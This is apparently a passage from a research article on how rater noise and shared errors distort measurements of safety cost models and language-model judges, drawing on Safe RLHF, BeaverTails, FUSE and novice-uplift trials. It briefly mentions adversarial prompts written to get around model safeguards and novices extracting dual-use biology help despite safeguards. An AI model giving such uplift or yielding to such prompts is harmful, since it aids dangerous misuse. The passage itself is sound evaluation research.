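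Cohen's kappa for the merged labels was 0.55. The earlier finding that 27.5% of re-rated prompts changed label seems to describe the same disagreement, but two annotators who disagreed on 27.5% of prompts could have a kappa of at most 0.49. Most of these prompts probably had more than two ratings. The dataset has 1,724 ratings of 1,275 prompts, and only 225 prompts had more than one rating, so those prompts had an average of about three each. If one annotator disagreed with two others on 27.5% of these prompts, then any two annotators disagreed on about 18%. That fits a kappa of 0.55 if roughly 72% of the labels were in one category.

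Neither figure describes ordinary data, because the researchers chose hard prompts. They trained a group of classifiers on an existing dataset, WildGuardMix, and kept prompts to which the classifiers gave a 35% to 65% probability of being harmful. In WildGuardMix, 70.1% of the chosen prompts were labeled adversarial, meaning the writer had tried to disguise a request or get around a model's safeguards.

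The new labels matched WildGuardMix's own for only 72% of prompts. This figure, too, probably exaggerates the error in the original dataset. The prompts were chosen because classifiers trained on WildGuardMix's labels were uncertain about them, and those classifiers were likely to be uncertain where the labels were inconsistent. The sample therefore probably contained an unusually high share of bad labels.

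People also disagreed about whether two descriptions of intent meant the same thing. In a separate check, a domain expert and another person compared 100 descriptions written by a language model with descriptions written by annotators. The two agreed in 80% of cases on whether the model's description was good enough.

All these labels are for prompts, so they can't give an error rate for ratings of responses. A response can make intent less important, for example by giving no useful information to anyone. It can also give raters more to disagree about, because they have to judge whether the information is correct and how much it helps. AIMS does show that raters often disagree about the user's purpose when it is hard to infer from the prompt, before they have seen a response.

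### Three specialists and a language-model judge

Specialists should be better than other raters at judging correctness and uplift. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with three experts in chemical and biological safety. They asked 12 commercial language models 200 open questions about biology and chemistry, and used GPT-4o-mini to score the responses that weren't refusals. GPT-4o-mini gave each response up to 25 points on each of four criteria: completeness, how easily someone could carry out the procedure, how easily they could get the materials, and how far the response went beyond public sources. A higher total meant more harmful content.

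The three experts rated 50 of these responses on the same scale, without knowing which model wrote them or how the judge had scored them. The ICC for a single expert was 0.853, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 0.90. When the experts sorted responses into safe, borderline and unsafe, their kappa was 0.68.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of a related check, in which the same experts rated how well models resisted repeated attempts to extract dangerous information. One table note gives 90 conversations, while the main text and the results table give 50. The note is probably a mistake, because 90 is the number of conversations the researchers used to compare GPT-4o-mini with other automatic judges. For the harm ratings, the paper consistently gives 50 responses.

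An ICC of 0.853 is far higher than the 0.186 for the three psychiatrists' severity ratings. The chemical and biological experts may have found their task more factual, or the responses they rated may have varied more in how dangerous they were.

#### Disagreement about uplift

The experts agreed least about how far responses went beyond public sources, which is close to judging uplift. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.535 for this component, compared with 0.817 for the total score. Two experts' scores for it averaged 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25, while the third's averaged 9.8. To judge uplift, an expert has to know both what the response contains and what a determined person could find elsewhere, and no one can know the whole public literature.

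The scoring guide may have made this harder. All four components share the same descriptions, in which 10 points means "textbook level" and 15 means "common knowledge". Most people would expect common knowledge to be less specialised than a textbook, and so to score lower. A response at the "common knowledge" level on every component would score 60 out of 100, although it might give a criminal nothing new.

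The other three components measure usefulness as much as danger, because a good laboratory manual is also complete, easy to follow and written for equipment people can get. Jin and colleagues drew 150 of their 200 questions from benchmarks on laboratory safety and protocols, so a high score may sometimes reflect a thorough answer to a question a chemistry student might ask.

One expert's harm scores averaged 36.3, compared with 46.1 and 43.7 for the other two. Jin and colleagues call this expert "stricter" because the expert avoided the top of the scale. But low scores on a harm scale mean less danger, so this expert would produce the lowest harm rate of the three under any fixed cut-off that separated them.

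#### A judge that ranks better than it scores

GPT-4o-mini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.627 with the experts' average (confidence interval 0.38 to 0.79). Error in the experts' ratings is part of the reason the correlation was not higher. GPT-4o-mini also scored the responses an average of 18.4 points higher than the experts did. When the researchers stretched the low-scoring expert's ratings to cover the full scale, the difference fell to 15.4 points, so that expert's use of the scale explains only a small part of the difference.

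The judge typically scored responses that most experts called safe about 32 points higher than the experts did, borderline responses 26 points higher, and unsafe responses only 2 points higher. If a score of 50 or more counts as harmful, a safe response that the experts score at 25 would get about 57 from the judge and be wrongly labeled harmful. An unsafe response that the experts score at 60 would get about 62 and be labeled correctly. Subtracting 18.4 from every judge score would correct the first label, but it would lower the second score to about 44, and that response would be wrongly labeled harmless.

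Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge to compare models, not to measure absolute risk. This is sensible, although the correlation was calculated on single responses and its confidence interval is wide. A cost model that learned to associate technical detail with danger could likewise rate far more responses as harmful than the experts did.

### Apparent harm and measured effect

Even close agreement between an evaluator and experts shows only that they judge a text to be similarly dangerous. To find out whether the text helps anyone do something dangerous, researchers have to give people access to a model and measure what those people can do.

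In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) studied 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, either with language models and the internet or with the internet only. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between the two conditions. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, each worked on coding tasks in one of the two conditions.

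People with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without access (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat specialists who had only the internet on three of the four tests that had specialist scores. However, the specialists had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and the participants knew whether they were using a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting the information despite the models' safeguards.

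A laboratory trial published in February 2026 had a very different result. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet only. Four of the 77 novices with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign that models helped novices complete the whole sequence, but with so few successes, the result is also compatible with a moderate benefit or a moderate disadvantage.

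These two results are consistent. The first study measured answers and computer work, where a model can do much of the task itself. Laboratory work also requires practical skill, which a correct written protocol may not provide. A rater might reasonably call a clear, accurate protocol dangerous because it contains everything the procedure requires, yet overestimate what a beginner could do with it.

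The trials can't show whether harm ratings of particular responses are correct, because they compared people with and without access to models over many conversations and didn't test whether responses rated more harmful gave people more help. A direct test would randomly give people responses with high or low harm ratings and measure how well they performed a harmless substitute for the dangerous task. The trials' results might also differ for people with laboratory experience, who could be better able to use a protocol, and for newer models, since both trials used models from mid-2025.

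Researchers also have to decide what their harm ratings should measure. If "harmful" means "contains information that could contribute to serious harm", the laboratory trial doesn't make a high rating wrong. If it means "makes serious harm more likely", a rating based only on the text leaves out most of the evidence.

### When a partial answer is the right one

Some developers now train models to give partial answers to dual-use questions. OpenAI's 2025 paper on safe completions describes training based on whether the response is safe rather than whether the user has bad intentions. The model should help as much as it can without breaking the safety rules.

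Under such a policy, a general explanation of motion sensors is a success, and step-by-step instructions for defeating a particular alarm are a failure. A refusal is harmless but needlessly unhelpful. If raters record only whether a response is harmful, they give the refusal and the general explanation the same label, although the developer wants only the explanation.

Under graded rules, raters have less need to guess who is asking, which was a source of disagreement in AIMS. Instead, they have to decide how much detail is too much, which depends heavily on uplift, the judgement on which the three specialists in *FUSE* agreed least. Graded rules may therefore replace one difficult judgement with another unless they give clear examples of acceptable and unacceptable detail.

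Simple methods for detecting refusals also become less reliable. Jin and colleagues classed a response as a refusal if a standard refusal phrase appeared in its first 500 characters, even if technical information followed. A partial answer may begin by declining to give certain details and then explain the subject in general terms. The filter would count it as a refusal and keep it from the judge, whether the rest was harmless or dangerous.

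A cost model trained on older labels can look worse after this kind of training. Suppose its labels followed PKU-SafeRLHF's strict rule, but the raters who check the policy's responses now allow general information and pass all partial answers that give it. Before training, 30 of the policy's 1,000 responses are partial answers of this kind, and the cost model scores 20 of them above zero. After training, 150 are partial answers, and it scores 100 of them above zero.

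If the cost model and the raters agree on everything else, the cost model's harm rate is 2 points too high before training and 10 points too high afterwards, so it understates the policy's improvement by 8 points. The gap comes entirely from the change in the rules, and the developer can close it by relabelling the training data.

### How lay raters probably err

Raters without specialist knowledge can make two opposite mistakes about dual-use content. They may rate a harmless response as harmful because the subject sounds dangerous, for example when a response about a poison contains only what an encyclopedia would. They may also rate a harmful response as safe because it is calm and technical and they don't recognise that one detail in it is the difficult step.

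Raters will probably mark a safety-trained model's harmless responses as harmful more often than they miss harmful ones, because the model should give many general answers about alarming subjects and few with dangerous detail. Misses could be more common among responses chosen for their dangerous technical content. The same raters could therefore overestimate the harm rate on ordinary prompts and underestimate it on specialised ones.

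The evidence for this is indirect. GPT-4o-mini's scores were most inflated on responses that experts considered safe, as one would expect from a reader who recognises a dangerous subject but not how much a response adds. But people may make different mistakes from a language model. The crowd's disagreements with trust-and-safety experts over the 350 conversations are also weak evidence, because many were about bias or company rules.

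Zhang and colleagues found that language models working alone often did better than novices using them. They think the novices didn't get the models' best answers. But some novices may instead have been unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one, in which case lay raters would have the same trouble. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Neither Jin and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues asked lay people and specialists to rate the same dual-use responses. To test the prediction, researchers could give both groups a set of responses that includes alarming but common information and neutral answers with dangerous details. Each rater would answer separate questions about intent, correctness, uplift and severity before choosing a label. If the groups differed mainly on uplift, giving raters a list of what is already public might bring their labels closer together,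 but it would not resolve a disagreement about acceptable risk.

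## Independent rating errors in response-by-response comparisons

Raters sometimes make mistakes for reasons unrelated to how hard a response is to judge, such as clicking the wrong button or losing concentration near the end of a shift. Such a mistake is an independent error if it is equally likely whether or not the cost model judged the response correctly. When researchers compare the model's labels with the raters' labels one response at a time, independent errors make nearly every cost model look less accurate than it is.

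The size of the effect depends on how often raters err, and the calculation is different for safe/unsafe labels, rankings and numerical scores.

### Safe/unsafe labels

Suppose a cost model mislabels 100 of 1,000 responses, and a rater independently mislabels 100 too. The rater will also be wrong on about 10 of the 100 responses the cost model got wrong. Because there are only two possible labels, both give the same wrong label to those 10, which count as agreement. Each is wrong alone on another 90, so they disagree on 180 responses. The measured gap is 18%, although the cost model mislabeled only 10% of the responses.

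In general, if the cost model errs on a share $c$ of responses and the rater on a share $h$, they disagree on a share

$$d = c(1-h) + h(1-c) = c + h - 2ch$$

| Cost model's true error | Rater never errs | Rater errs on 5% | Rater errs on 10% | Rater errs on 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 14% | 23% |
| 10% | 10% | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| 20% | 20% | 23% | 26% | 32% |

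The measured gap exceeds the true gap by $h(1-2c)$. This excess is positive for any cost model that is right more than half the time, and it is largest for the most accurate models. When a cost model is perfect, every mistake by the rater is counted as an error by the model. The excess is zero for a model that labels by coin toss, because it disagrees with the rater on 50% of responses however careful the rater is.

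*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result, that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can be a lower bound on its accuracy against the truth. The formula above is consistent with this as long as errors are independent, but mistakes that the raters and the cost model share can push measured accuracy above true accuracy.

Turning the formula round gives the true gap from the measured one:

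$$c = \frac{d-h}{1-2h}$$

The unified cost model in Safe RLHF differed from the crowdworkers' labels on 14.17% of responses. If the crowdworkers independently mislabelled 5% of them, the cost model's error rate was 10.2%. If they mislabelled 10%, it was 5.2%, and if they mislabelled 14.17%, the cost model made no errors. Without a good estimate of the crowdworkers' error rate $h$ on those responses, we can't tell whether the cost model is very good or mediocre.

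The formula is only approximate when error rates differ between harmful and harmless responses. The two imaginary raters, one now standing in for the cost model, each catch 85% of harmful responses and pass 97% of harmless ones. When half the responses are harmful, each rater errs on 9% of them all, and the formula predicts 16.4% disagreement. The actual figure is 15.7%, because both raters make most of their mistakes on harmful responses, so their mistakes coincide slightly more often than the formula assumes. Applying the formula separately to harmful and harmless responses, then combining the results, gives the exact figure.

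### Differences between two cost models

Independent errors also make cost models look more alike. If two models have true error rates $c_1$ and $c_2$ and the same raters check both on the same responses, the difference between their measured gaps is

$$d_1 - d_2 = (1-2h)(c_1 - c_2)$$

Suppose one cost model errs on 5% of responses, another errs on 15%, and the raters independently err on 15%. The models would disagree with the raters on 18.5% and 25.5% of responses, so a 10-point difference in error rates would appear as a 7-point difference. The weaker model makes three times as many mistakes as the stronger one but would appear to make only 1.4 times as many.

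The better model still scores better on average, but the smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance. If the two models' errors are also independent of each other, a researcher needs roughly $1/(1-2h)^2$ times as many rated responses as with perfect labels to detect the difference with the same confidence, or about twice as many in this example.

*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) found this problem in software that detects controversial topics. It simulated true labels and predictions to find the highest score a dataset could support at its level of annotator agreement. It concluded that one commonly used dataset was exhausted, and that researchers would need more data with the same level of agreement to tell techniques apart with confidence. A safety team that keeps improving its cost model against the same few hundred single-rater labels could also exhaust them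 without noticing.

### Rankings and the limit set by one rater

A judge can follow the experts' consensus more closely than the experts follow each other. Jin and colleagues write that this is impossible, and researchers often make the same mistake when they treat the agreement between raters as the most that a model could achieve.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested the idea with simulated annotators. Two annotators labelled each item "yes" or "no" with a probability that depended on one underlying number. Each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model trained on their labels had an average kappa of about 0.35 with the annotators, compared with 0.16 between the two annotators.

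The model did better because it always gave the more likely label, while each annotator sometimes gave the less likely one. Noise in both annotators' labels lowers their agreement with each other, but only the annotator's noise lowers agreement between an annotator and a consistent model.

In further simulations, the model still often beat the annotators when they had different thresholds for saying "yes" or were more consistent. It did worse than they did when it had too little of the information they used. Richie and colleagues also cite an earlier review that found 20 real systems, in six papers, that agreed with annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other.

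#### Deriving the limit

There is still a limit on how well any model can match one rater, and the agreement between raters determines the range in which that limit can fall. Suppose raters choose the more harmful of two responses. For a given pair, let $m$ be the share of raters in the pool who would give the more popular answer, between 0.5 and 1. Two raters drawn at random agree with probability $m^2 + (1-m)^2$. A cost model does best by always giving the popular answer, which matches a random rater with probability $m$.

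Now write $m = (1+g)/2$, where $g$ is the majority's lead: 0 if raters split evenly on the pair and 1 if they are unanimous. The chance that two raters agree becomes $(1+g^2)/2$, and the best possible accuracy becomes $(1+g)/2$. If the raters agree on a share $A$ of all pairs, the average of $g^2$ must be $2A-1$. That leaves some freedom in the average of $g$:

- It is highest when every pair is equally hard. Then $g = \sqrt{2A-1}$ for all of them.
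- It is lowest when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. Then $g$ is always 1 or 0, so $g^2 = g$, and the average of $g$ is $2A-1$.

The best possible accuracy against one rater therefore satisfies

$$A \;\le\; \text{best accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

This limit can be no lower than the agreement between raters. In the first simulation by Richie and colleagues, where the two labels were about equally common, the upper end for kappa is $\sqrt{0.16} = 0.40$ by the same reasoning, and the model's 0.35 falls just below it.

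#### Safe RLHF's rankings

Dai and colleagues reported that crowdworkers agreed with each other 66.53% of the time on safety, a figure that probably, from the context, refers to rankings. If so, the limit on how often a model can match human rankings is between 66.5% and 78.7%. Their four cost models matched them on 70.44% to 76.07% of pairs.

These results are better than they would seem if a good model could score near 100%, because the limit is at most 78.7%. The limit is that high if every pair has a correct order and each rater gets 21.3% of the pairs wrong. Under this assumption, the earlier formula gives a true gap of 14.5% for the unified model, whose measured gap is 29.6%, and 4.7% for the round 2 model, whose measured gap is 23.9%.

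If the agreement figure applies to the test pairs, the models' scores rule out the other extreme, where every pair is either obvious to everyone or a coin toss. All four models scored above 66.5%, which would be impossible in that case.

The real limit is probably somewhat below 78.7%, because the pairs can't all have been equally hard when the rule that safe responses outrank unsafe ones settled some of them in advance. If all the raters saw the same safe/unsafe labels and the rule settled a quarter of the pairs, the limit would be 74.8%, which is lower than the round 2 model's score. Either the rule settled fewer pairs than that, or the agreement figure doesn't apply to the pairs used to test that model.

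#### Who supplied the test labels

The limit applies when each test label comes from one rater, drawn from the same pool as the raters whose agreement was measured. Ji and colleagues had one crowdworker label each question-answer pair in the smaller BeaverTails dataset. Their cost model has the same accuracy on safe/unsafe labels as the round 1 cost model in Safe RLHF, and the accompanying reward models also match in accuracy. The two papers therefore probably describe the same models. If so, each round 1 test label came from one rater.

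It is unclear how many people ranked each test pair in the later rounds. If those labels were majority votes of three raters, the upper end of the range would rise from 78.7% to 88.4%, and the cost models' scores would look less impressive. The lower end would not change, because a majority vote on a pair that divides raters evenly is as random as a single rating.

BeaverTails also provides a warning about taking an agreement figure from one dataset and applying it to another:

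| | Agreement between raters | Range for the limit | Cost model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe/unsafe labels | 81.68% | 81.7% to 89.8% | 95.62% |
| Rankings | 60.91% | 60.9% to 73.4% | 74.37% |

Both accuracies are above the limit. The ranking accuracy exceeds it by one point on a test set of about 3,000 pairs, which could be luck, but the label accuracy exceeds it by nearly six points, which is too large a gap to be luck. The agreement figures come from the larger version of the dataset and the accuracies from the smaller one, whose labels may have been more consistent, for example because the quality control staff had corrected more of the slips.

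Another explanation is that the cost model learned the habits of particular raters. The derivation assumes that a cost model has no information about who rated a response. But if one crowdworker labelled several responses to the same prompt, and those responses were split between the training and test sets, the model could have learned that person's view of the prompt.

The Safe RLHF models from rounds 2 and 3 and the unified model matched 84.54% to 85.88% of safe/unsafe labels, which is inside the range. If the 81.68% agreement also holds for their test labels, these models could be within four to five points of the best possible score, or already at it.

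### Numerical scores

For numerical ratings, researchers usually report the correlation between the human scores and the cost model's. Independent errors lower this correlation. Each human rating can be written as $r = t + e$, where $t$ is the true severity and $e$ is an error unrelated to $t$ or the cost. The error does not change the covariance between rating and cost, but it increases the variance of the ratings. The correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so it gets smaller.

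The psychologist Charles Spearman published the general formula for this in 1904, and statisticians call the effect attenuation:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{R_1 R_2}$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores. When the aim is to judge the cost model's scores as they stand, its reliability can be set to 1, so that any noise in those scores still counts against it. For the human side, the ICC serves as the reliability. A cost model that tracked true severity perfectly could then have a correlation of at most $\sqrt{\text{ICC}}$ with the ratings:

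| Ratings | ICC, one rater | Highest correlation with one rater | Highest correlation with the average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatrists, severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Psychiatrists, active listening | 0.295 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Chemical and biological experts, harm | 0.853 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

Active listening was the factor on which the three psychiatrists were most consistent, and even there a perfect model would reach only about 0.54 with one of them. A developer who tested a cost model against one psychiatrist's severity ratings and found a correlation of 0.40 might conclude that the model was weak, when hardly any model could have done better. (This treats the psychiatrists' disagreements as errors and not as differences in values.)

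The limits in the table are slightly too strict for some kinds of ICC. If one expert scores everything lower than the others by the same amount, the kind that Jin and colleagues used counts that difference as error, even though it doesn't reduce a correlation.

#### How much rater noise explains in FUSE

The same formula can show that noise is *not* the main problem. In FUSE, GPT-4o-mini's harm scores had a correlation of 0.627 with the average of three experts. Averaging three ratings with an ICC of 0.853 gives a reliability of

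$$\frac{3 \times 0.853}{1 + 2 \times 0.853} = 0.946$$

The square root of this is 0.972, and $0.627 / 0.972$ is about 0.645. Removing the experts' noise therefore raises the correlation by less than 0.02. Even with the lowest ICC in the confidence interval, 0.76, the corrected value is only 0.66. (Strictly, the formula is for ordinary correlations and this one is a rank correlation, but the difference is unlikely to matter much here.)

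The small sample creates far more uncertainty. With 50 responses, the original confidence interval ran from 0.38 to 0.79, and the correction moves it to about 0.39 to 0.81.

Jin and colleagues' claim about the ceiling is also inconsistent with their own figures. A perfect judge could have a correlation of up to 0.97 with the experts' average, well above the 0.85 that measures how closely one expert's ratings follow another's, so GPT-4o-mini had plenty of room to improve.

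Some of the remaining difference may come from noise or quirks in the judge. When five other language models rescored 360 of the responses, their rank correlations with GPT-4o-mini ranged from 0.416 to 0.581, far below the agreement among the experts. Independent errors by the experts cannot explain why GPT-4o-mini scored responses 18.4 points higher on average, because such errors mostly cancel out when averaged.

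#### Comparing correlations between studies

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected correlations between language-model judges and experts from 13 studies. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. One of the lower values, 0.483, was for GPT-4o's scores of counselling responses on five subjective aspects of safety.

GPT-4o's low correlation with the experts on counselling may reflect errors in its judgments or in the experts' ratings. The corrected correlation would be 0.89 if the experts' ratings had a reliability of 0.295, like the psychiatrists' ratings of active listening, but 0.52 if they had a reliability of 0.853. Readers need to know the reliability of the human ratings to interpret a low correlation on a subjective task.

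### When a model seems to agree as well as people do

Noisy ratings make a common test of whether a model can replace a human rater much too easy to pass. Many papers report both how well people agree with each other and how well a model agrees with people. If the second figure is at least as high as the first, the authors often conclude that the model can replace a human rater.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, demonstrated the problem on data that have nothing to do with safety. In MNLI, a well-known language dataset, five people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers had Claude 3 Sonnet label the same items 20 times each and took its most frequent answer. They then compared this answer with the human majority:

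| Items | Share of dataset | Alpha between people | Alpha between human majority and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Over the whole dataset, the model seems to agree with people slightly more than they agree with each other. But its agreement with them is well below 100% on the items where they were unanimous, which is where the human label is most likely to be right.

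Part of the explanation is the same as for rankings. The 0.70 comes from comparing one person's noisy answers with another's, while the 0.72 comes from comparing two majority answers, which contain much less noise. A model can therefore make more mistakes than a typical person and still get a similar score.

Contested items add to the effect. Elangovan and colleagues simulated two people and a labeller that answered "yes" or "no" at random. When the people disagree, the random answer has to match one of them. The random labeller matches each person about half the time, however many items are contested, so in a set where the people agree on only 30% of items, it matches each of them more often than they match each other.

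Noise in human ratings can also hide a consistent fault in a model's ratings. In a second dataset, three experts scored the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. Another model, Mistral Large, scored the same summaries but never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, although the experts' median score was 5 for more than 24% of them. Alpha between the model's scores and the experts' median was still 0.49, close to the 0.55 between the experts themselves. On the 12% of summaries where all three experts agreed, the model's alpha fell to 0.35.

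#### The objection to using unanimous items

A serious objection to the comparison on unanimous items is that alpha between people is 1.00 there because the researchers selected items on which people agreed. No rater, human or machine, could be expected to match that score. Selection also lowers the values on the contested items. Over a whole dataset, two independent raters from the same pool would be expected to agree on a yes-or-no question at least half the time, so the simulated case with 30% agreement could only be a subset picked for its disagreements.

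A fairer test would hide one person's label, select the items on which the other four agree, and measure how often the hidden person and the model each match those four. If we treat the five people as interchangeable, we can estimate the hidden person's match rate from the published shares. The selected items would include all the unanimous ones, which make up 58% of the dataset. They would also include a fifth of the items that split four to one, another 5% of the dataset, because the dissenter is the hidden person one time in five. The hidden person would therefore match the other four on 58 of every 63 selected items, or 92%.

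The model matched the majority on 89% of the unanimous items and 78% of the four-to-one items, so it would match on about 88% of this selection. Its error rate of about 12% is still higher than a person's 8%, but this difference is much smaller than the one between 1.00 and 0.83.

Another limitation of unanimous items is that they are easier. Their labels are cleaner, but a model's error rate on them is probably lower than on other items, and borderline responses are often the ones that matter most for a cost model.

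#### The same test with harm ratings

Ratings of the 350 conversations by 112 crowd raters can be used to check whether this happens with harm. Two individual raters correlated at only about 0.25, while GPT-4 correlated at 0.59 with the average of all 112. That average has a reliability of about 0.97, so correcting for rater noise raises the 0.59 only to about 0.60. The attenuation formula predicts that GPT-4's correlation with a single rater would drop to about $0.60 \times \sqrt{0.25} = 0.30$.

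A researcher with only two ratings per conversation would thus find that GPT-4 agreed with people (0.30) slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.25), and might reasonably call it as good as a human rater. With all 112 ratings, the same researcher would find that GPT-4's correlation was 0.59, while a perfect judge could reach 0.99. The 0.30 is a prediction from the formula, but anyone with the original ratings could check it directly.

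Selecting only conversations with unanimous ratings wouldn't work with so many raters. If each of 100 raters had a 5% chance of dissenting on a clear case, fewer than 1% of clear cases would get unanimous ratings. A threshold such as 90% agreement would be more practical.

*MHSafeEval* (2026) comes closer to a direct test. Two experts independently labelled 100 client-counsellor dialogues as harmful or harmless, and the researchers compared a language model's labels with each expert's and with the experts' consensus. Raw agreement ranged from 77.9% to 86.8%, and in all three comparisons the model caught at least 91.5% of the dialogues labelled harmful. But kappa was only 0.327 to 0.387.

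If independent slips by the experts were the main cause of the low kappa, kappa should be much higher for the consensus labels, where one expert's slip has less influence. For example, if the model were perfect, 85% of the dialogues were harmful and each expert mislabelled 15% of all dialogues, kappa would be about 0.54 with one expert and about 0.89 on the dialogues where both experts agreed. The published values differ by at most 0.06. So most of the disagreement probably comes from the model, which seems to have marked many harmless dialogues as harmful, or from a difference between its severity scale and the experts' idea of harm. The kappa values are imprecise because there were only 100 dialogues and apparently few were harmless, so a larger sample might still show some effect of the experts' slips.

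## Errors that raters and cost models share

Suppose a developer gives its raters a list of harms that doesn't include reckless financial advice. A chatbot tells a pensioner to put all her savings into one cryptocurrency, and the raters mark the response harmless because nothing on the list covers it. A cost model trained on their labels gives similar responses a cost below zero, which classifies them as harmless. Other raters who check the model using the same list agree with it. If the developer meant financial ruin to count as harm, the model and both groups of raters are wrong, but the measured gap between the model and the raters on these responses is zero.

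A shared error is a mistake that raters and the cost model both make on the same response. Unlike independent errors, shared errors hide the cost model's mistakes, and enough of them make the model look better than it is.

### How many shared errors it takes

As before, the cost model errs on a share $c$ of responses and the rater on a share $h$. Let $j$ be the share on which both are wrong. The cost model is then wrong alone on $c - j$ and the rater on $h - j$. With only two possible labels, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong alone, so

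$$d = (c - j) + (h - j) = c + h - 2j$$

If the errors are independent, $j = ch$, which gives the earlier formula. When the cost model and the rater each err on 10% of responses, the measured gap can be anything from 20% to zero:

| Share of the rater's errors that the cost model repeats | Both wrong ($j$) | Measured gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% | 18% | 10% |
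| 50% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| 80% | 8% | 4% | 10% |
| All | 10% | 0% | 10% |

Subtracting the cost model's error, $c$, from both sides of the formula gives $d - c = h - 2j$, which is negative when $j$ is more than half of $h$. The measured gap, $d$, therefore understates the cost model's error exactly when the model repeats more than half of the human errors.

A very accurate cost model makes too few mistakes to cross this threshold. If it errs on 3% of responses and the raters err on 10%, it can repeat at most 30% of their errors, and the measured gap will be at least 7%.

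Safe RLHF's unified cost model disagreed with the crowdworkers' labels on 14.17% of responses. If the crowdworkers mislabelled 10% of responses, the model's true error rate was about 5% with errors independent of theirs, 14% if it repeated half of their errors, and 20% if it repeated four-fifths of them. The published accuracy would be the same in all three cases.

Correcting for rater error as if it were independent of the model's error can make the estimate less accurate. In the table's 80% row, that correction would turn a measured gap of 4% into an error rate of −7.5%, which is impossible. In the 50% row, it would give an error rate of zero, which a developer might believe. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* tested several correction methods on simulated medical tests. All of them performed poorly when the test and the reference made correlated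 errors, which the methods weren't designed to handle.

A test that shares errors with its reference can also look better than it is on sensitivity and worse than it is overall. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives an invented example in which a new test catches 80% of typhoid cases and the reference test catches only 50%. Because the two tend to miss the same patients, the new test appears to catch 96% when judged against the reference. But the example's figures also imply that the tests disagree on 14.8% of patients, although the new test is wrong on only 12%. The new test repeats 36% of the reference's errors, which is enough to inflate its sensitivity, but disagreement would understate its error rate only if it repeated more than half. A cost model that shares errors with human raters could likewise appear to catch more harm than it does, yet appear less accurate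 overall than it is.

### Why more raters don't help

Suppose a cost model and every available rater mislabel the same 80 of 1,000 responses. The cost model and each rater also make 20 independent mistakes among the other 920. A majority vote removes most of the raters' independent mistakes but none of the shared ones:

| Raters per response | Error in the majority label | Measured gap | True gap |
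|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 8.1% | 2.1% | 10% |
| Very many | 8.0% | 2.0% | 10% |

Adding raters makes the gold labels slightly more accurate but moves the measured gap further from its true value. Two of these raters would also agree on about 96% of responses, which could easily persuade a developer that the labels were sound.

Dentistry has a real example of a shared error. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) reviews software that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. One commercial system had a sensitivity of 92.3% measured against the consensus of people reading the same X-ray, but 47.9% measured against an independent three-dimensional scan. Differences between the two evaluations may explain some of the drop, but ordinary X-rays miss many lesions, especially small ones, and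 having more dentists read the same image wouldn't reveal them.

Harm raters and cost models often see only the text. If a response gives a dangerous dose in a confident tone, both may lack the information to recognise the danger. This is an inference, and it applies better to factual dangers than to insults, which are visible in the text.

### The same people or the same guideline

The simplest way for raters and a cost model to share errors is for the same people to label both the training data and the evaluation data. The cost model learns their habits, and they apply the same habits when they evaluate. Dai and colleagues write that "our crowdworkers" labelled the trained policies' responses, but they don't say whether the same people had labelled the training data.

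Using new raters removes errors caused by personal habits but not those caused by mistakes in the guideline. Safe RLHF's 14 harm categories include financial crime, but none clearly covers ruinous advice that breaks no law. Labeling the cryptocurrency advice "safe" is therefore correct if the developer claims only that responses avoid those 14 harms, but it is an error shared by the raters and the cost model if the developer claims that the policy is harmless in the ordinary sense.

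A prompted language model can be given the same guideline as human raters without learning from their labels. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three authors rated 150 responses from 1 to 5, using the same definitions they had given to a language-model judge. They compared each author's ratings, and then the judge's, with the average of the other two authors' ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.807 for the authors and 0.786 for the judge.

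This is good evidence that the judge applied the definitions much as the authors did, but not that the definitions were right, since everyone used the same ones. The authors use the judge only to measure changes in harm during training, not absolute levels. This sensibly guards against a judge that is always slightly lenient, but it wouldn't reveal a kind of harm that the definitions omit and that training makes more common.

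#### Unhelpful answers in Anthropic's data

A guideline can also cause problems by specifying too little. To build its helpful-and-harmless dataset in 2022, Anthropic had crowdworkers provoke a model and then pick the more harmful of two responses. Anthropic gave them no definition of harm and no instruction to consider anything else. Many developers have since trained models on the crowdworkers' preferences.

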